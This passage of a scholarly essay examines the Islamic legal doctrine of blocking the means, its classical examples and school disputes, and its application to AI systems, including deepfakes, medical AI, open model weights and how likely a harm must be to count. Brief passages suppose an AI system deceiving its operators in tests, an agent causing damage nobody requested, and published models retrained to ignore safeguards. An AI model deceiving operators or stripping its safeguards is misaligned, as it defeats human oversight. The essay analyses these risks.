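Several scholars have claimed that the schools disagree mostly about words. Al-Qarafi wrote that the Malikis are not the only ones who block means, but only do it more than others. Al-Shatibi thought that al-Shafi'i accepted the principle in general but did not apply it to credit sales because he found stronger evidence against doing so. Al-Ahidab calls the dispute mostly verbal, with real consequences in a few cases, such as whether a dying man may marry.

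The schools agree about the extremes. All of them forbid digging a pit in a dark road, and all allow vineyards. Shafi'is also forbid selling weapons to an enemy, which looks very much like blocking a means. Yet Carr, a modern teacher of the school, gives a plain no in *Does the Shafi’i school use Sadd al-Dharia’ as a source of law?*

Jurists who agree on a ruling may still disagree about the reason for it. If several people commit a murder together, al-Shafi'i would have them all executed. A Maliki might explain this as blocking a means to harm, because murderers could otherwise avoid execution by acting with an accomplice. But Salleh and colleagues list other possible grounds for al-Shafi'i's opinion, including a ruling by the caliph Umar and the agreement of the Companions. A jurist who relied on Umar's ruling would have no general principle to apply to other cases.

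The real disagreement is over acts that lead to harm often but not usually. Malikis forbid them for everybody, while Shafi'is presume they are lawful and deal with offenders when there is proof. Al-Qarafi reported that the disputed credit sales gave rise to a thousand questions peculiar to Malik. He found the same split over craftsmen. The ordinary rule would be to trust them with customers' goods, but Malikis make them pay for goods that disappear in their workshops, so that they are not tempted to steal.

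For a new technology, then, the choice of school could matter most when abuse is common but most users are innocent.

### Opening the means

Jurists who judge means by their ends must do so for good ends as well as harmful ones. Al-Qarafi wrote that just as one must block some means, one must open others. For example, people obliged to attend Friday prayer are also obliged to walk to the mosque. He added that a means ranks below its end, and the walk has no value once the prayer is over.

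Opening the means (*fath al-dhara'i*) covers permitting or requiring an act because it leads to a benefit. *The Tenth Source* applies it to trades that a society cannot do without. Not everyone has to become a builder, but someone must, and the whole community is at fault if no one does.

More surprisingly, jurists sometimes permit what is normally forbidden. Muslims may not give money to an enemy at war with them, because it makes the enemy stronger, but they may pay a ransom to free prisoners, or pay a hostile state to leave them alone when they are too weak to fight it. Some Malikis and Hanbalis also let pilgrims pay off robbers who block the road to Mecca. Abd al-Rahman requires in each case that the benefit outweigh the harm.

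This makes the doctrine less cautious than its name suggests. Someone who would open a means and someone who would block it are both predicting what the same act will lead to, and either may be wrong. For example, paying a ransom frees today's prisoners but may encourage the enemy to take more.

### When a weightier benefit lifts the ban

Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim also concluded that if jurists forbid something only because of what it leads to, the prohibition should give way when a weightier benefit is at stake. What God forbids for its own sake is much harder to excuse, and is generally allowed only out of necessity.

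Looking at an unrelated woman is the standard example. Men should normally avoid it because it may lead to fornication, but a suitor may look at the woman he hopes to marry, and a witness may look at the woman he has to identify. Each has a good reason, short of an emergency, that outweighs a modest risk, though no such reason would make fornication itself lawful.

Ibn Taymiyya did not apply this consistently. In passages that Al-Shaykh and al-Raysuni quote, he wrote that acts that usually lead to something forbidden are themselves forbidden without qualification. He said the same of acts that may or may not lead there, if human nature inclines people that way. For acts that lead there only occasionally, he allowed an exception where the benefit is greater. Elsewhere, though, he wrote that even acts that often lead to wrong are forbidden only if no greater benefit outweighs the harm. This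 second rule is more permissive and not easy to reconcile with the first.

Because of this exception, it matters why something is forbidden. People who want a ban lifted will argue that it only blocks a means, while their opponents will argue that the thing is evil in itself. A Hanbali would probably not use the exception to allow the two sales of the merchant's cloth, however badly the buyer needed money. If the sales are a loan at interest, they are already usury, not just a means to it.

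### Stratagems, preliminaries and caution

Blocking the means is easy to confuse with three other ideas.

A legal stratagem (*hila*) is a lawful-looking act that someone performs to escape a rule. For example, a rich man might give his property away just before the yearly alms fall due and take it back afterwards. A stratagem always has a purpose behind it, while a means can be entirely innocent, as when the believers said *ra'ina*. People use stratagems to get around the law, and jurists block means to stop them or to prevent some other harm. Ibn al-Qayyim thought that nobody could consistently block means and allow stratagems, since stratagems would let people do what the blocking was meant to prevent.

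The resale of the cloth belongs to both categories, because the parties use a stratagem and the Malikis respond by blocking a means. This partly explains the confusion. The chapter *Characteristic features of Sharī‘ah* reports that Malikis and Hanbalis reject such devices while Hanafis and Shafi'is recognise their legal effects. According to Abd al-Rahman, however, the Hanafis did not allow anyone to act with the aim of defeating a rule. Some stratagems are harmless. For example, Abu Hanifa advised a man who had sworn not to eat a certain loaf that he could crumble it and cook it into a porridge until it was no longer bread.

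A preliminary to a duty is something without which one cannot perform the duty, such as the walk to Friday prayer, so the rule about preliminaries depends on strict necessity. Its counterpart for prohibitions covers cases such as two pieces of meat, one lawful and one from an animal that died on its own, when nobody can tell which is which. The only sure way to avoid the forbidden piece is to eat neither. Abd al-Rahman would base the whole doctrine of blocking the means on this idea, but the doctrine also covers acts that make a wrong more likely without being necessary to it. Insulting an idol is one example, because it may provoke an idolater to blaspheme, but he can blaspheme without it. For this reason, the thirteenth-century Maliki Abu al-Abbas al-Qurtubi treated acts that inevitably involve something forbidden as a separate topic from blocking the means.

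The third idea is caution (*ihtiyat*), which in personal conduct means taking the safer course when one is unsure what the law requires or what the facts are. Muslims associate it with a hadith in which the Prophet says that the lawful and the forbidden are clear, and that doubtful matters lie between them. He says that whoever avoids these matters protects his religion and his honour, while whoever enters them is like a shepherd who grazes his flock beside a ruler's private pasture and will soon find the flock inside.

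Al-Baji took this hadith as proof that jurists should block means. Ibn Hazm read it as advice to be scrupulous, and observed that the land beside the private pasture is not part of it. Ibn Hazm's reading is more convincing. The hadith does not show that every shepherd must stay well away, even if a cautious one chooses to. A jurist who blocks a means goes beyond personal caution by restricting other people's freedom, including that of people who are sure they can be trusted.

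The line is not always clear, because jurists also appeal to caution when they make general rules. Al-Shatibi wrote that the sharia is built on caution and on guarding against whatever might lead to harm. Hamad (2024), in *The Principle of Precaution and Its Maqāṣidī Implications*, treats caution as a rule that should shape how a whole society behaves. But caution can also do harm. Abu Zahra noticed that some upright people refused to manage orphans' property, for fear of wronging the orphans or being accused of it. Their refusal presumably left the job to less scrupulous people.

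## Which AI systems can be forbidden as means to harm

The fullest attempt to apply blocking the means to AI is a March 2026 study by Al-Ahidab, a legal theorist at Majmaah University in Saudi Arabia. She presumes that a technology is permissible and asks which uses lead to harm. Her preferred definition covers lawful acts that someone uses to cause harm, or that usually lead to harm, when the harm outweighs the benefit. That definition would make it hard to forbid an AI system with many innocent users, but some of her rulings are stricter.

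Each ruling protects one of five essentials. She lists honour where other jurists put progeny.

| Use of AI | What Al-Ahidab blocks | What she leaves open | Essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | The technology in general, or only its abuse (she gives both rules) | Medical training | Honour |
| Recommender systems | Systems that probably deceive buyers | Recommendations based on true data | Wealth |
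| Medical diagnosis | Full reliance on the machine | Use under a doctor's supervision | Life |
| Surgical robots | Operations without human direction | Operations that a surgeon directs | Life |
| Assistants for mental work | Full reliance, or starting when one fears it will end that way | Use as an aid to one's own thinking | Intellect |

### Deepfakes and recommendations

Al-Ahidab is harshest on deepfakes. She describes forgers who put real people into pornography, extort money, or fake statements by politicians and religious scholars, and she worries that people will stop trusting recordings. She concedes that the technology has benefits but says forbidding it is safer, because tolerating it would lead people to take violations of honour lightly. She makes an exception for medical training, where synthetic videos can protect patients' privacy.

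Her findings include a narrower rule, which forbids deepfakes only when someone misuses them. Her conditions for using AI include a third version, which bans altering anyone's image or voice without permission. These rules conflict when an elderly actor agrees to let a film studio make him look thirty. The general ban would forbid this, while the other two rules would allow it.

The rule about permission is probably the best of the three. It covers the pornographer and the voice-cloning fraudster but not the actor, and it does not require anyone to guess at motives. It doesn't cover some harms, such as a fake video of a battle in which no real person appears.

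She considers recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, a neutral means. She would block one if there is a preponderant belief that it leads to harm, specifically deception. For example, a shop might label an item its best seller when nobody has bought it, or invent reviews. She compares this with *najsh*, in which a man bids for goods he does not want so that somebody else will pay more.

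The Prophet forbade *najsh*, so if the comparison holds, a jurist can condemn the false label without the doctrine of blocking the means. The doctrine would matter more for a system that makes no false claims but has enough information about its users to make them overspend. Al-Ahidab notes that many people follow recommendations without checking them and that the systems may influence them without their noticing. She nevertheless permits recommendations based on true data, as long as they promote nothing forbidden. Elsewhere she would ban applications that cause addiction or control behaviour by hidden means, which might cover the worst recommendation systems.

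### Medicine and mental work

In medicine, she blocks full reliance on the machine. A doctor may use AI to help read a scan but may not let it replace his own judgment. If he relies entirely on a system he knows is badly trained, he deliberately shares in the harm.

That last case is easy, but the general rule is harder to defend. She says AI can make up for a shortage of specialists, yet a clinic without specialists may have nobody qualified to supervise the diagnosis. She also accepts that well-trained algorithms may outperform some experts at finding hidden diseases, and where they do, a doctor who overrules the algorithm may add errors. On her account, full reliance is forbidden because it leads to deaths, so good evidence that it saved lives would remove the reason for the ban.

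Her argument about surgical robots has a similar weakness. She reasons that if human surgeons make mistakes, unsupervised robots will make worse ones, which does not follow. Her examples are a robot that froze during an operation, burns from an electrical fault, and errors by surgeons with too little training on the equipment. These are good reasons for maintenance and training, but poor evidence about robots that operate alone, since she says that surgeons direct the current ones.

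She also attributes a ruling on surgical robots to the 2025 session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy. As she quotes it, the robots are lawful unless they lead to harm, human neglect or a loss of responsibility, in which case jurists must block the means. That session's resolution on AI, Resolution 258, contains no such sentence and does not mention blocking the means.

Her ruling on assistants for mental work, such as chatbots that reason, plan and write, depends on the person using them. A teacher may prepare lessons with one unless the school requires unaided work, but a student who hands in its answers as his own is cheating. She also forbids relying fully on an assistant because it lets the mind stagnate, and she forbids anyone who fears becoming that reliant from starting to use one.

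She supports this with verses that urge people to reflect, but gives no evidence of how often users stop thinking for themselves. The advice is sensible for somebody who knows his own weaknesses, but others could not enforce it as a rule because they cannot check what a user fears.

### Six conditions and a review before launch

Al-Ahidab ends with six conditions for using AI:

1. The purpose must be lawful, and each project must pass a test of its intended use and its likely effect on the five essentials.
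2. Developers must protect privacy, which rules out tracking people without their explicit consent.
3. Developers must control what a system produces, for example with filters against pornography.
4. The system must serve the five essentials and not damage them.
5. Users must know when a machine has produced an answer or decision, and companies must explain how their systems work and correct errors.
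6. Somebody must assess a system's effects before its launch.

The sixth condition adds the most to Resolution 258. Al-Ahidab wants bodies of religious scholars and scientists to examine major projects before release, because some harms are hard to remedy once they have spread. She supports this with verse 17:36, which tells people not to pursue what they have no knowledge of. Such a review would let outsiders examine the developer's evidence before the public bears the risk. But she does not explain how likely a harm must be for the reviewers to refuse a project, or whether the burden of proof falls on them or on the developer.

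*Kerangka Fiqh Dalam Kecerdasan Buatan* (Mohd Khalid, Wahid and Faid, 2026) takes a milder approach. Its flowchart has eight steps, and blocking the means is the fourth. If a system might cause harm through error or misuse, the developer adds controls and carries on. If it fails one of the other checks, the developer changes it. No path through the chart leads to forbidding the system. This is reasonable for the paper's own examples, halal certification and sighting the new moon, where people can usually correct a mistake. But a version of the doctrine that never blocks anything is not much use for a system that nobody knows how to control.

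Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues (2025), computer scientists in Indonesia, argue mainly from the protection of honour and life in *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*. Their framework draws on a review of ten studies. They accept deepfakes in film, teaching and historical restoration, but want the law to recognise damage to reputation and mental health. They also recommend audits of AI models, permanent watermarks and lessons in checking information before sharing it.

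Jurists can condemn fake pornography directly, as an attack on someone's honour. They need the doctrine of blocking the means only to forbid the tool that makes it. No known fatwa from 2025 or 2026 expressly invokes the doctrine to forbid an AI system.

### Is the means a model, a feature or a use?

Al-Ahidab treats each use of AI as if it were a separate product, but one general-purpose model may be able to draft a lesson, read a scan, recommend a phone and imitate a voice. Her rulings would then make the same model both permissible and forbidden, so a jurist first has to decide whether the means is the model or each use of it.

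If the means is the whole model, the doctrine of blocking the means will hardly ever apply, because most of what people do with such a model is harmless. The model would be like a vineyard, which al-Qarafi said no jurist forbids. If the means is a single use, the doctrine adds little, since fraud and forgery are forbidden anyway. The doctrine is most useful when applied to features. A feature that undresses people in photographs has few innocent uses, and a developer may be able to remove it without removing anything else.

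But either side can exploit the choice. A company can make a dangerous ability look trivial by counting it as a tiny share of everything its model does, while a critic can make the same ability look wicked by describing it narrowly enough. No known juristic text settles the choice for AI. The classical examples suggest blocking the smallest thing whose removal would prevent the harm. When some people in Medina were using *ra'ina* ("attend to us") as an insult, God told the believers to give up that one word, and they went on speaking to the Prophet. The smallest thing will be the whole model if its dangerous knowledge cannot be separated from the rest.

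A system that rarely leads to harm can still contribute to many harms if enough people use it. If one request in 100,000 leads to a serious fraud, a system that answers a billion requests a day would contribute to 10,000 frauds a day. Al-Ahidab's definition depends on whether an act usually leads to harm, and answering a request almost never does. But when she discusses online fatwas, she considers how often forbidden results occur at a given time, and would lift the ban once they became rare. By that test, 10,000 frauds a day could justify a restriction.

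### Grapes, weapons and other people's choices

The classical jurists did not always excuse a supplier because someone else chose to do the harm. Their rulings are therefore relevant to a developer who might argue that criminals are responsible for what they do with its model. Al-Shatibi, whom Al-Ahidab follows here, forbade selling weapons to an enemy at war, although the enemy decides whether to use them, because the harm is likely enough to count as certain and the seller is helping others in sin and aggression.

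Selling grapes to a known winemaker is a harder case than growing them for the public. *Al-Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi handbook, allows the sale of grape juice to a man who will make wine from it, but disapproves of selling weapons during civil strife. The weapon can do harm as it is, while the juice must first be made into wine. Hanbalis forbid both sales when the seller knows what the buyer intends.

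By analogy, the Hanafi distinction might excuse the developer of a model that criminals had to retrain before it was useful to them. It would not excuse the developer of a model that wrote working attack software on request. Under the Hanbali rule, the developer's knowledge would be decisive. A company that sells access to millions of strangers resembles a grower selling grapes at a public market, but once it learns that a customer runs a fraud ring, it resembles a grower selling to a known winemaker and has to stop. A company that runs the model on its own servers can often find this out, so choosing not to check should not excuse it.

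Al-Ahidab is inconsistent about who is responsible for misuse. She argues against scholars who would ban cryptocurrencies outright, saying that misuse should count against the people who misuse them, but she does not apply the same reasoning to makers of deepfake tools. She could defend the difference by how often each is misused. She reports that most deepfakes are pornographic, and a tool that people mostly abuse comes much closer to her definition of a means.

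The appeal to other people's choices fails when an AI agent does damage that nobody asked for, because no other person's decision comes between the developer and the victim. Such an agent is more like al-Qarafi's well in the public road.

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that developers set by training it. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model privately, and can often retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Al-Ahidab does not discuss publishing weights, and there is no known fatwa on it, so what follows extends her reasoning to that case.

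Several of her conditions assume that the developer still controls the system. Once other people have the weights, the developer cannot repair their copies, close their accounts or see what they are doing. Someone running a model privately can often switch off the watermarks that Uriawan and colleagues recommend. The developer's last chance to block the means is therefore before publication, so a review before launch matters far more for a model with open weights than for one that stays on a company's servers.

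But permanence does not make publication a means to harm, since a harmless model remains harmless however many copies people make. Publication also has benefits that count in favour of opening the means. A hospital can run a published model without sending patients' records to a company, and independent researchers can examine it for faults. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another prevents little harm.

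A jurist could reasonably ask for supervised access first, because a developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. If abuse turned out to be rare and mild, the developer could publish the weights later. This would delay publication, and it would not reveal every kind of abuse, because people may do things with a private copy that they would not try while a company was watching.

### The ban on women driving

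Critics of blocking the means object that a jurist can use it to forbid almost anything, since almost anything might lead to harm. Saudi Arabia's former ban on women driving is a notorious example. *How Did the Saudi Religious Establishment Fall into the Trap of Women Driving?* (Noon Post, 2017) collects the arguments for the ban. Abd al-Aziz Ibn Baz, a former grand mufti, held that driving would lead to women being alone with men, unveiling and mixing with men carelessly. Salih al-Fawzan objected that a woman with her own car and key could go wherever she liked, by day or night. Another preacher, Salih al-Luhaydan, claimed without any medical basis that driving damages the ovaries.

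Khaled Abou El Fadl, a professor of Islamic law in Los Angeles, criticised this style of reasoning in *Speaking in God's Name* (2001). He objected that Saudi jurists restricted women because men might be tempted, so that women bore the consequences of men's lack of self-control. He also accused such jurists of presenting their own assumptions about society as God's will.

King Salman ended the ban on women driving by a royal order on 26 September 2017, and women began driving legally in June 2018. According to the order, most members of the Council of Senior Scholars, the kingdom's highest religious body, considered driving permissible in principle, and the remaining objections were that it might lead to harm, a possibility that did not reach certainty or preponderant belief.

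Defenders of the doctrine can therefore reply that its conditions were never met and that the jurists who supported the ban misapplied it. Those jurists also neglected the harm done by the ban, which led to exactly the kind of situation Ibn Baz had wanted to prevent. Sulayman Aba al-Khayl, a member of the Council, pointed out that families had to hire foreign drivers, who were then alone with the women they drove.

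The reply describes the doctrine correctly, but it does not explain why the conditions restrained nobody for so long. The grand mufti was still warning in April 2017 that women driving could open "doors of evil", and the evidence can hardly have changed in the five months before the order. Women already drove in neighbouring Kuwait and Bahrain, so jurists could have checked their predictions there. Noon Post attributes the reversal to the ambitions of the crown prince, Muhammad bin Salman, and reports that only days before the order the authorities had suspended a preacher for speaking against women driving.

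The Council played down the change. Arab News' *Letting women drive in Saudi Arabia ‘does not conflict with Shariah’* (2017) quotes it as saying that scholars' earlier opinions concerned "virtues and vices", not driving itself. The New Arab's *Saudi religious authorities back women driving, contradicting years of strict opposition* translates the remark as a reference to benefits and disadvantages. Arab News' *Muslim World League chief* (2017) reports that another member, Mohammed al-Issa, said the arguments of "an isolated group" should not deny women their rights. But that group included a former grand mufti and the current one.

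Only some of Al-Ahidab's rulings on AI would meet the standard in the royal order. Her case against tools for making fake pornography rests on abuse that has already harmed real people. But when she forbids someone to start using a chatbot for fear of becoming dependent on it, she relies on a prediction about that person's character, much as supporters of the driving ban did.

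## How likely a harm must be before it counts

King Salman's order on women driving set aside the remaining objections because the harm they predicted fell short of both certainty and preponderant belief. These terms belong to a scale of likelihood that jurists apply to many questions, from whether a worshipper is clean enough to pray to whether a court may execute a murderer. It is much less clear whether a sufficiently grave harm counts even when its likelihood is low.

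### Certainty, belief, doubt and fancy

Jurists usually distinguish four states of mind. The modern Shi'i account *Certainty Is Not Challenged By Doubt* and al-Haj's lecture in *QWD023 Coherence of Sharia* assign nearly identical percentages to them.

| Grade | Meaning | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (*yaqin*) | No doubt remains | 100 (or 0, for certainty that something is false) |
| Belief (*zann*) | One possibility is more likely, but the other remains open | 51 to 99 |
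| Doubt (*shakk*) | The two possibilities are equal | 50 |
| Fancy (*wahm*) | The less likely of the two possibilities | 1 to 49 |

Preponderant belief is the stronger kind of belief. According to a Qassim University study of things the law treats as non-existent, a belief is preponderant when the person has dismissed the other possibility, and such a belief can stand in for certainty.

Jurists do not always keep to these definitions. The Qassim study notes that in books of fiqh "doubt" often means any hesitation, even when one side is more likely. Theologians supplied much of the vocabulary, and they disagreed about what counts as certain. *Certainty and probability, from theology to the ‘servant’ sciences* (Wagih, 2017) finds that their disagreement spread to legal theory and the study of hadith.

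### What doubt cannot undo

*Maxims of Islamic Jurisprudence* translates Article 4 of the Mejelle as "Certainty is not dispelled by doubt". Jurists derive the maxim from a hadith about a man who suspects he has broken wind while praying. The Prophet tells him to carry on unless he hears a sound or notices a smell. The maxim can also count against the person who doubts. A man who knows he borrowed money 20 years ago, but doesn't know whether he repaid it, still owes the debt.

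The eleventh-century Shafi'i jurist al-Juwayni objected to the maxim that doubt does not dispel certainty, because a person who doubts is no longer certain. He argued that the maxim can only mean that people should go on acting on what they used to be sure of, and that even this does not always hold. According to al-Zarkashi, in *al-Manthur fi al-Qawa'id*, al-Juwayni held that where there is a clear sign, the jurist should judge by the sign and ignore the earlier state. Where there is no sign, al-Shafi'i would keep to the earlier certainty. By this reasoning, an AI developer could not rely on a model's clean record once tests had produced clear signs of trouble.

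The result also depends on what people presumed before the doubt arose. Al-Zarkashi gives three examples from another Shafi'i, Abu Hamid:

- In a town of Muslims and Zoroastrians where neither group predominates, someone finds a slaughtered sheep. It is forbidden, because meat is presumed forbidden until people know that the slaughter was lawful.
- Someone finds discoloured water, which may be impure or may only have stood too long. It is usable, because water is presumed clean.
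- Someone trades with a man most of whose wealth is unlawful. The trade is disliked but not forbidden, because these particular goods may be lawful.

A jurist could not have predicted the ruling in either the first or the last example from the likelihood of harm alone. Nobody may eat the sheep in the first example, even though it may well be lawful, and the trade in the last is allowed even though the goods are probably tainted.

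### A fancy and a possibility with evidence

Article 74 reads "No weight is attached to mere supposition" in the English text on the website of the International Islamic University Malaysia (IIUM). The word translated as "supposition" is related to *wahm*, or fancy. For example, if creditors prove their claims and their witnesses know of no other creditors, a judge pays them at once rather than holding back money in case another turns up.

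The preceding article, article 73, suggests that a possibility is fancy when no evidence supports it, rather than whenever it is less than 50% likely. A 50% threshold would rule out a great many warnings about technology. The original text of article 73 means that something is no longer proof when evidence supports a contrary possibility. IIUM's translation, "Probability, even though based upon evidence, is not proof", is misleading. In the drafters' example, a dying man says that he owes money to one of his heirs. His word does not count unless the other heirs confirm it, because his illness is a reason to suspect that he wants to favour that heir. If he had said the same thing in good health, the suspicion would be mere supposition and the admission would stand.

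The judge needs only a basis for suspecting that the dying man is lying, not a finding that he probably is. On this reading, whether a possibility counts depends partly on evidence. The possibility that an AI system might deceive its operators is a fancy if someone has simply imagined it, but it has evidence behind it if the system has been caught deceiving them in a test, even if serious deception remains unlikely. However, the article only takes away the force of one man's admission and does not forbid anyone to do anything.

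### Al-Shatibi's four grades

Al-Shatibi sorted acts by how likely they are to lead to harm. Al-Ahidab summarises his scheme before applying it to AI.

| The act leads to harm | Example | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly | Digging a well behind a house door in the dark | Forbidden, and the digger pays for injuries |
| Rarely | Digging a well where people seldom pass | Permitted |
| Usually | Selling weapons to an enemy at war | Forbidden |
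| Often, but not usually | Credit resales that can hide a loan at interest | Malikis and Hanbalis forbid them; al-Shafi'i allows them |

Al-Shatibi treated the sale of weapons like the well behind the door because preponderant belief is enough for practical rulings. There is also little dispute that acts that rarely cause harm are allowed, since people could not dig wells if a remote chance of an accident made digging wrong.

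The credit resales divide the schools because they fall between these cases. Abuse is common, but a judge looking at one resale has no preponderant belief that it hides a loan. Al-Shafi'i judged each sale on its own, while Malik judged the practice as a whole, so they could agree on the facts about the market and still rule differently.

The case also shows a fault in the percentages. A harm that follows a third of the time would be a fancy in al-Haj's scheme, and fancies are disregarded. But Malikis forbid the sale, so they do not disregard every harm below 50%. The scale of certainty, belief, doubt and fancy describes what someone thinks about a single case, while "rarely" and "often" describe what happens over many cases. A new technology may have no earlier cases to count, which would leave a jurist with only the first scale.

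### Does a graver harm need less proof?

Al-Shatibi graded acts by how likely they were to cause harm, not by how bad the harm would be. His grades therefore don't reflect the difference between a fall into a well, which can kill, and a disguised loan, which costs money.

His treatment of rare harms suggests that their severity makes no difference. He argued that no benefit in this world is entirely free of harm, so the law goes by what usually happens. His examples include courts, which take lives and property on the word of witnesses who may be lying or mistaken. The law accepts this risk even though an innocent person could be executed. But a society cannot do without courts, so the example supports tolerating rare deaths for something indispensable much more strongly than for a convenience.

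Jurists also say that the rare has no ruling of its own, and the Qassim study lists "the rare is like the non-existent" among its maxims. Article 42 of the Mejelle similarly gives effect to what is common, not what is infrequent. These maxims mostly help jurists decide which cases a general rule should fit. For example, a judge may declare a man dead and divide his estate once he has been missing for so long that he has almost certainly died, even though a few people live to a very great age. If he comes home, he can at least claim his property. A jurist who cited the maxim to dismiss a rare disaster would be using it for a different purpose.

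There is also evidence that the gravity of a harm does matter, including a case in which al-Zarkashi gives it as the reason. A murdered man's heir may demand the killer's execution or pardon him. Suppose the heir appoints an agent to carry out the execution and then goes away. Normally the agent's authority would continue until someone showed that it had ended. But on one view the agent may not proceed, because the heir may have pardoned the killer since, and an execution is so grave that the agent must take that doubt into account.

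This is close to what a critic of a dangerous technology needs, because the pardon may be quite unlikely and a mistake would be irreversible. But it is only one view, and the heir loses very little under it, since he can come back and confirm his decision. The same reasoning may not justify permanently giving up something valuable.

Severe punishments follow a similar rule. Rabb (2015), in *"Reasonable Doubt" in Islamic Law*, argues that jurists developed a doctrine of reasonable doubt out of reports of early judicial practice, and gave it the standing of a foundational text. A judge must be surer before ordering an amputation than before ordering someone to pay a debt. The doctrine restrains whoever is about to do something grave, so both sides of a dispute about AI can use it. A critic can apply it to a developer about to release a system that may kill people, and the developer can apply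 it to a state about to close a business. Closing a business is the easier of the two to reverse, which favours the critic.

The Qassim study makes a wider exception to article 74, for matters that call for caution. It cites a Hanafi rule that where something may be forbidden, a fancy counts as an established fact. For example, people may exchange wheat for wheat only in equal amounts, because a surplus is usury. If they trade two heaps by guesswork, the sale is void, even though the heaps may well be equal. Taj al-Din al-Subki said more generally that caution means treating the non-existent as existing and the fancied as verified.

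The study explains the law's strictness here by the fact that equality is a condition of the sale and the traders have not met it, rather than by the gravity of usury as a sin. The traders had to weigh the wheat, and nobody had to prove that the heaps were unequal. The example therefore supports putting the burden of proof on someone who needs to meet a condition. A jurist who thought that Resolution 258 made safety a condition for using AI could cite the example against a developer who had never tested for a danger.

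The importance of a question can even raise the standard of proof. In *The Economy of Certainty*, Zysow (2013) shows that Hanafi theorists wanted better-attested hadith for rules of general concern than for legal details. The usual explanation is that if the Prophet had given a rule that everyone needed, many people would have passed it on. That reasoning does not apply to predictions about AI, but the Hanafi position is a reason not to assume that jurists always accept weaker evidence when more is at stake.

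### Whether an expected event counts as an actual one

Shafi'i writers on maxims, among them al-Zarkashi and al-Suyuti, asked whether the law should treat an expected event as if it had already happened, and they did not reach a single answer. Al-Suyuti discusses a man who prays in a shirt that covers him while he stands but will expose him when he bows. One view is that his prayer is invalid from the start. The stronger view is that it is valid until he bows, even though he knows the shirt will expose him.

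Other rulings address events that have not yet happened. Al-Ashbi (2017) defends treating the expected as actual and wants jurists to prepare for future cases. He relies partly on legal suppositions, by which the law treats something absent as present, or the reverse. According to the Qassim study, however, al-Qarafi held that a supposition needs a cause, ends when that cause disappears, and must match reality as far as possible. A jurist could therefore treat a future harm as present only if something that already exists gave reason to expect it.

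Jurists must also be able to predict what a ruling will lead to. Al-Sususa, in *The Conditions for Considering Outcomes*, tells them to do this by studying the time, the place and the surrounding circumstances. This is fairly easy for something as simple as a shirt, but for an AI system that surprises its own developers, a jurist would have to rely on experts, who may disagree.

The question is more about when a harm counts than about how likely it is. The man's exposure is almost certain, so the example is of little use for judging a disaster that may never come.

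### One forbidden thing among many

Sometimes people know that something forbidden is present but not which thing it is. Al-Ghazali's best-known example is a man who has a foster sister, whom he may not marry, but does not know who she is. If she is one of ten women, he may marry none of them, but if she lives somewhere in a large town, he may marry a woman from that town. Al-Ghazali set no exact boundary but considered a group large if an onlooker could not easily count it at a glance, so ten or twenty is few and a thousand is many. For numbers in between, he told people to consult their conscience.

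The Shafi'is do not always require people to avoid the whole group. Al-Zarkashi reports that if one of two vessels holds impure water, a person may look for signs of which is clean and use that one. If a garment has an impure stain that nobody can find, its owner must wash all of it. Washing a garment is a small burden compared with refusing to marry anyone in a city, so the size of the burden, and not only the likelihood, seems to affect these rulings.

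Murtada Ansari, the Shi'i jurist, explained the distinction between small and large groups by probability. He contrasted poison in one of two vessels with poison in one of two thousand, and argued that sensible people ignore the danger in the second case. The example is a poor one for his purpose, because many people would refuse to drink at odds of one in two thousand if they had other water, but would accept the same odds if the worst outcome was a stomach ache. His reasoning is more convincing for impurity than for poison, which suggests that the severity of a harm affects how small its probability must be before people may ignore it.

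If an AI company learned that one of its five models contained a hidden fault that would help criminals, the small-group rule would favour withdrawing all five until engineers found it. If the fault was in one of a million models on a public website, the rule would not require everyone to stop using the site. In both cases somebody knows the fault exists. The hidden-item rulings do not cover cases where people are unsure whether the group contains anything dangerous.

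### The duty to avert a possible harm

Theologians went further than most jurists. The Mu'tazila, a school of theology that gave reason a large role in ethics, held that reason obliges people to avert a harm that is merely possible. Shi'i theologians adopted the rule. Its main use was to prove that everyone must inquire into religion, as Abd al-Jabbar, a Mu'tazili judge who died in 1025, argued at length. The argument runs as follows:

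1. A person hears that there may be a God who punishes those who ignore Him.
2. The person cannot rule this out, and so has reason to fear it.
3. Inquiry can show whether the fear is justified and how to escape the punishment.
4. Reason obliges people to avert a harm they fear, if they are able to.
5. Therefore the person must inquire.

On this view, the duty had to come from reason, because otherwise people could silence a prophet. They could tell him that they need not examine his message until they know his law binds them, and that they cannot know this until they have examined it.

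Theologians of the rival Ash'ari school agreed that inquiry is a duty but held that only revelation can make it one. They cited Qur'an 17:15, in which God says He does not punish people before sending a messenger. Al-Ghazali added that inquiry may itself be dangerous. A man who tried to thank a king by prying into his private life might be punished for it, and so might someone who speculates about God without permission. If inquiring and not inquiring could both lead to harm, the rule gives no way to choose between them.

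Shi'i jurists later asked how far the rule extends into law. Muhammad Kazim al-Khurasani, who died in 1911, thought that it covers punishment in the next life but not every worldly harm. He pointed out that people accept even harms they know will happen when they have good reasons, and that neither reason nor the law condemns them for it. Many Shi'i jurists also hold that God would not punish anyone for breaking a rule He had not made known. If so, someone who has searched and found no prohibition has no punishment to fear. Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, who died in 1980, disagreed, arguing that God's right to obedience covers even duties that people only suspect, unless God has excused people from them.

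The rule is weak authority for banning a technology, because it concerned a person's own fate, the feared punishment could be everlasting, and the remedy was to think. It better supports a duty to investigate. Similarly, in the law of purity, a traveller who has no water may clean himself with dust. Al-Zarkashi explains that if the traveller then merely imagines there is water nearby, his purification lapses because he now has to look for it. It lapses even if there turns out to be no water. By analogy, a possibility of harm too weak to justify forbidding an AI system could still oblige its developer to test for the danger before continuing.

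### Turning the grades into numbers

Percentages help show that the grades leave out the size of the harm. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of killing a million people and another has a 90% chance of killing a hundred. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives 10,000 expected deaths for the first and 90 for the second. Someone who only asked whether the harm was more likely than not would act against the second system and ignore the first.

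The grade can also depend on how a jurist frames the question. A disaster with a 1% chance each year is rare in any one year, but if the chance stays the same, the probability that it happens at least once in 70 years is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%. Considering the steps of an argument together can instead lower the grade. If a disaster requires two independent events and each is 70% likely, a jurist may expect both, but the chance that both occur is only 49%. A jurist can't determine from the maxims or the modern percentages which period to use or whether to judge the steps separately.

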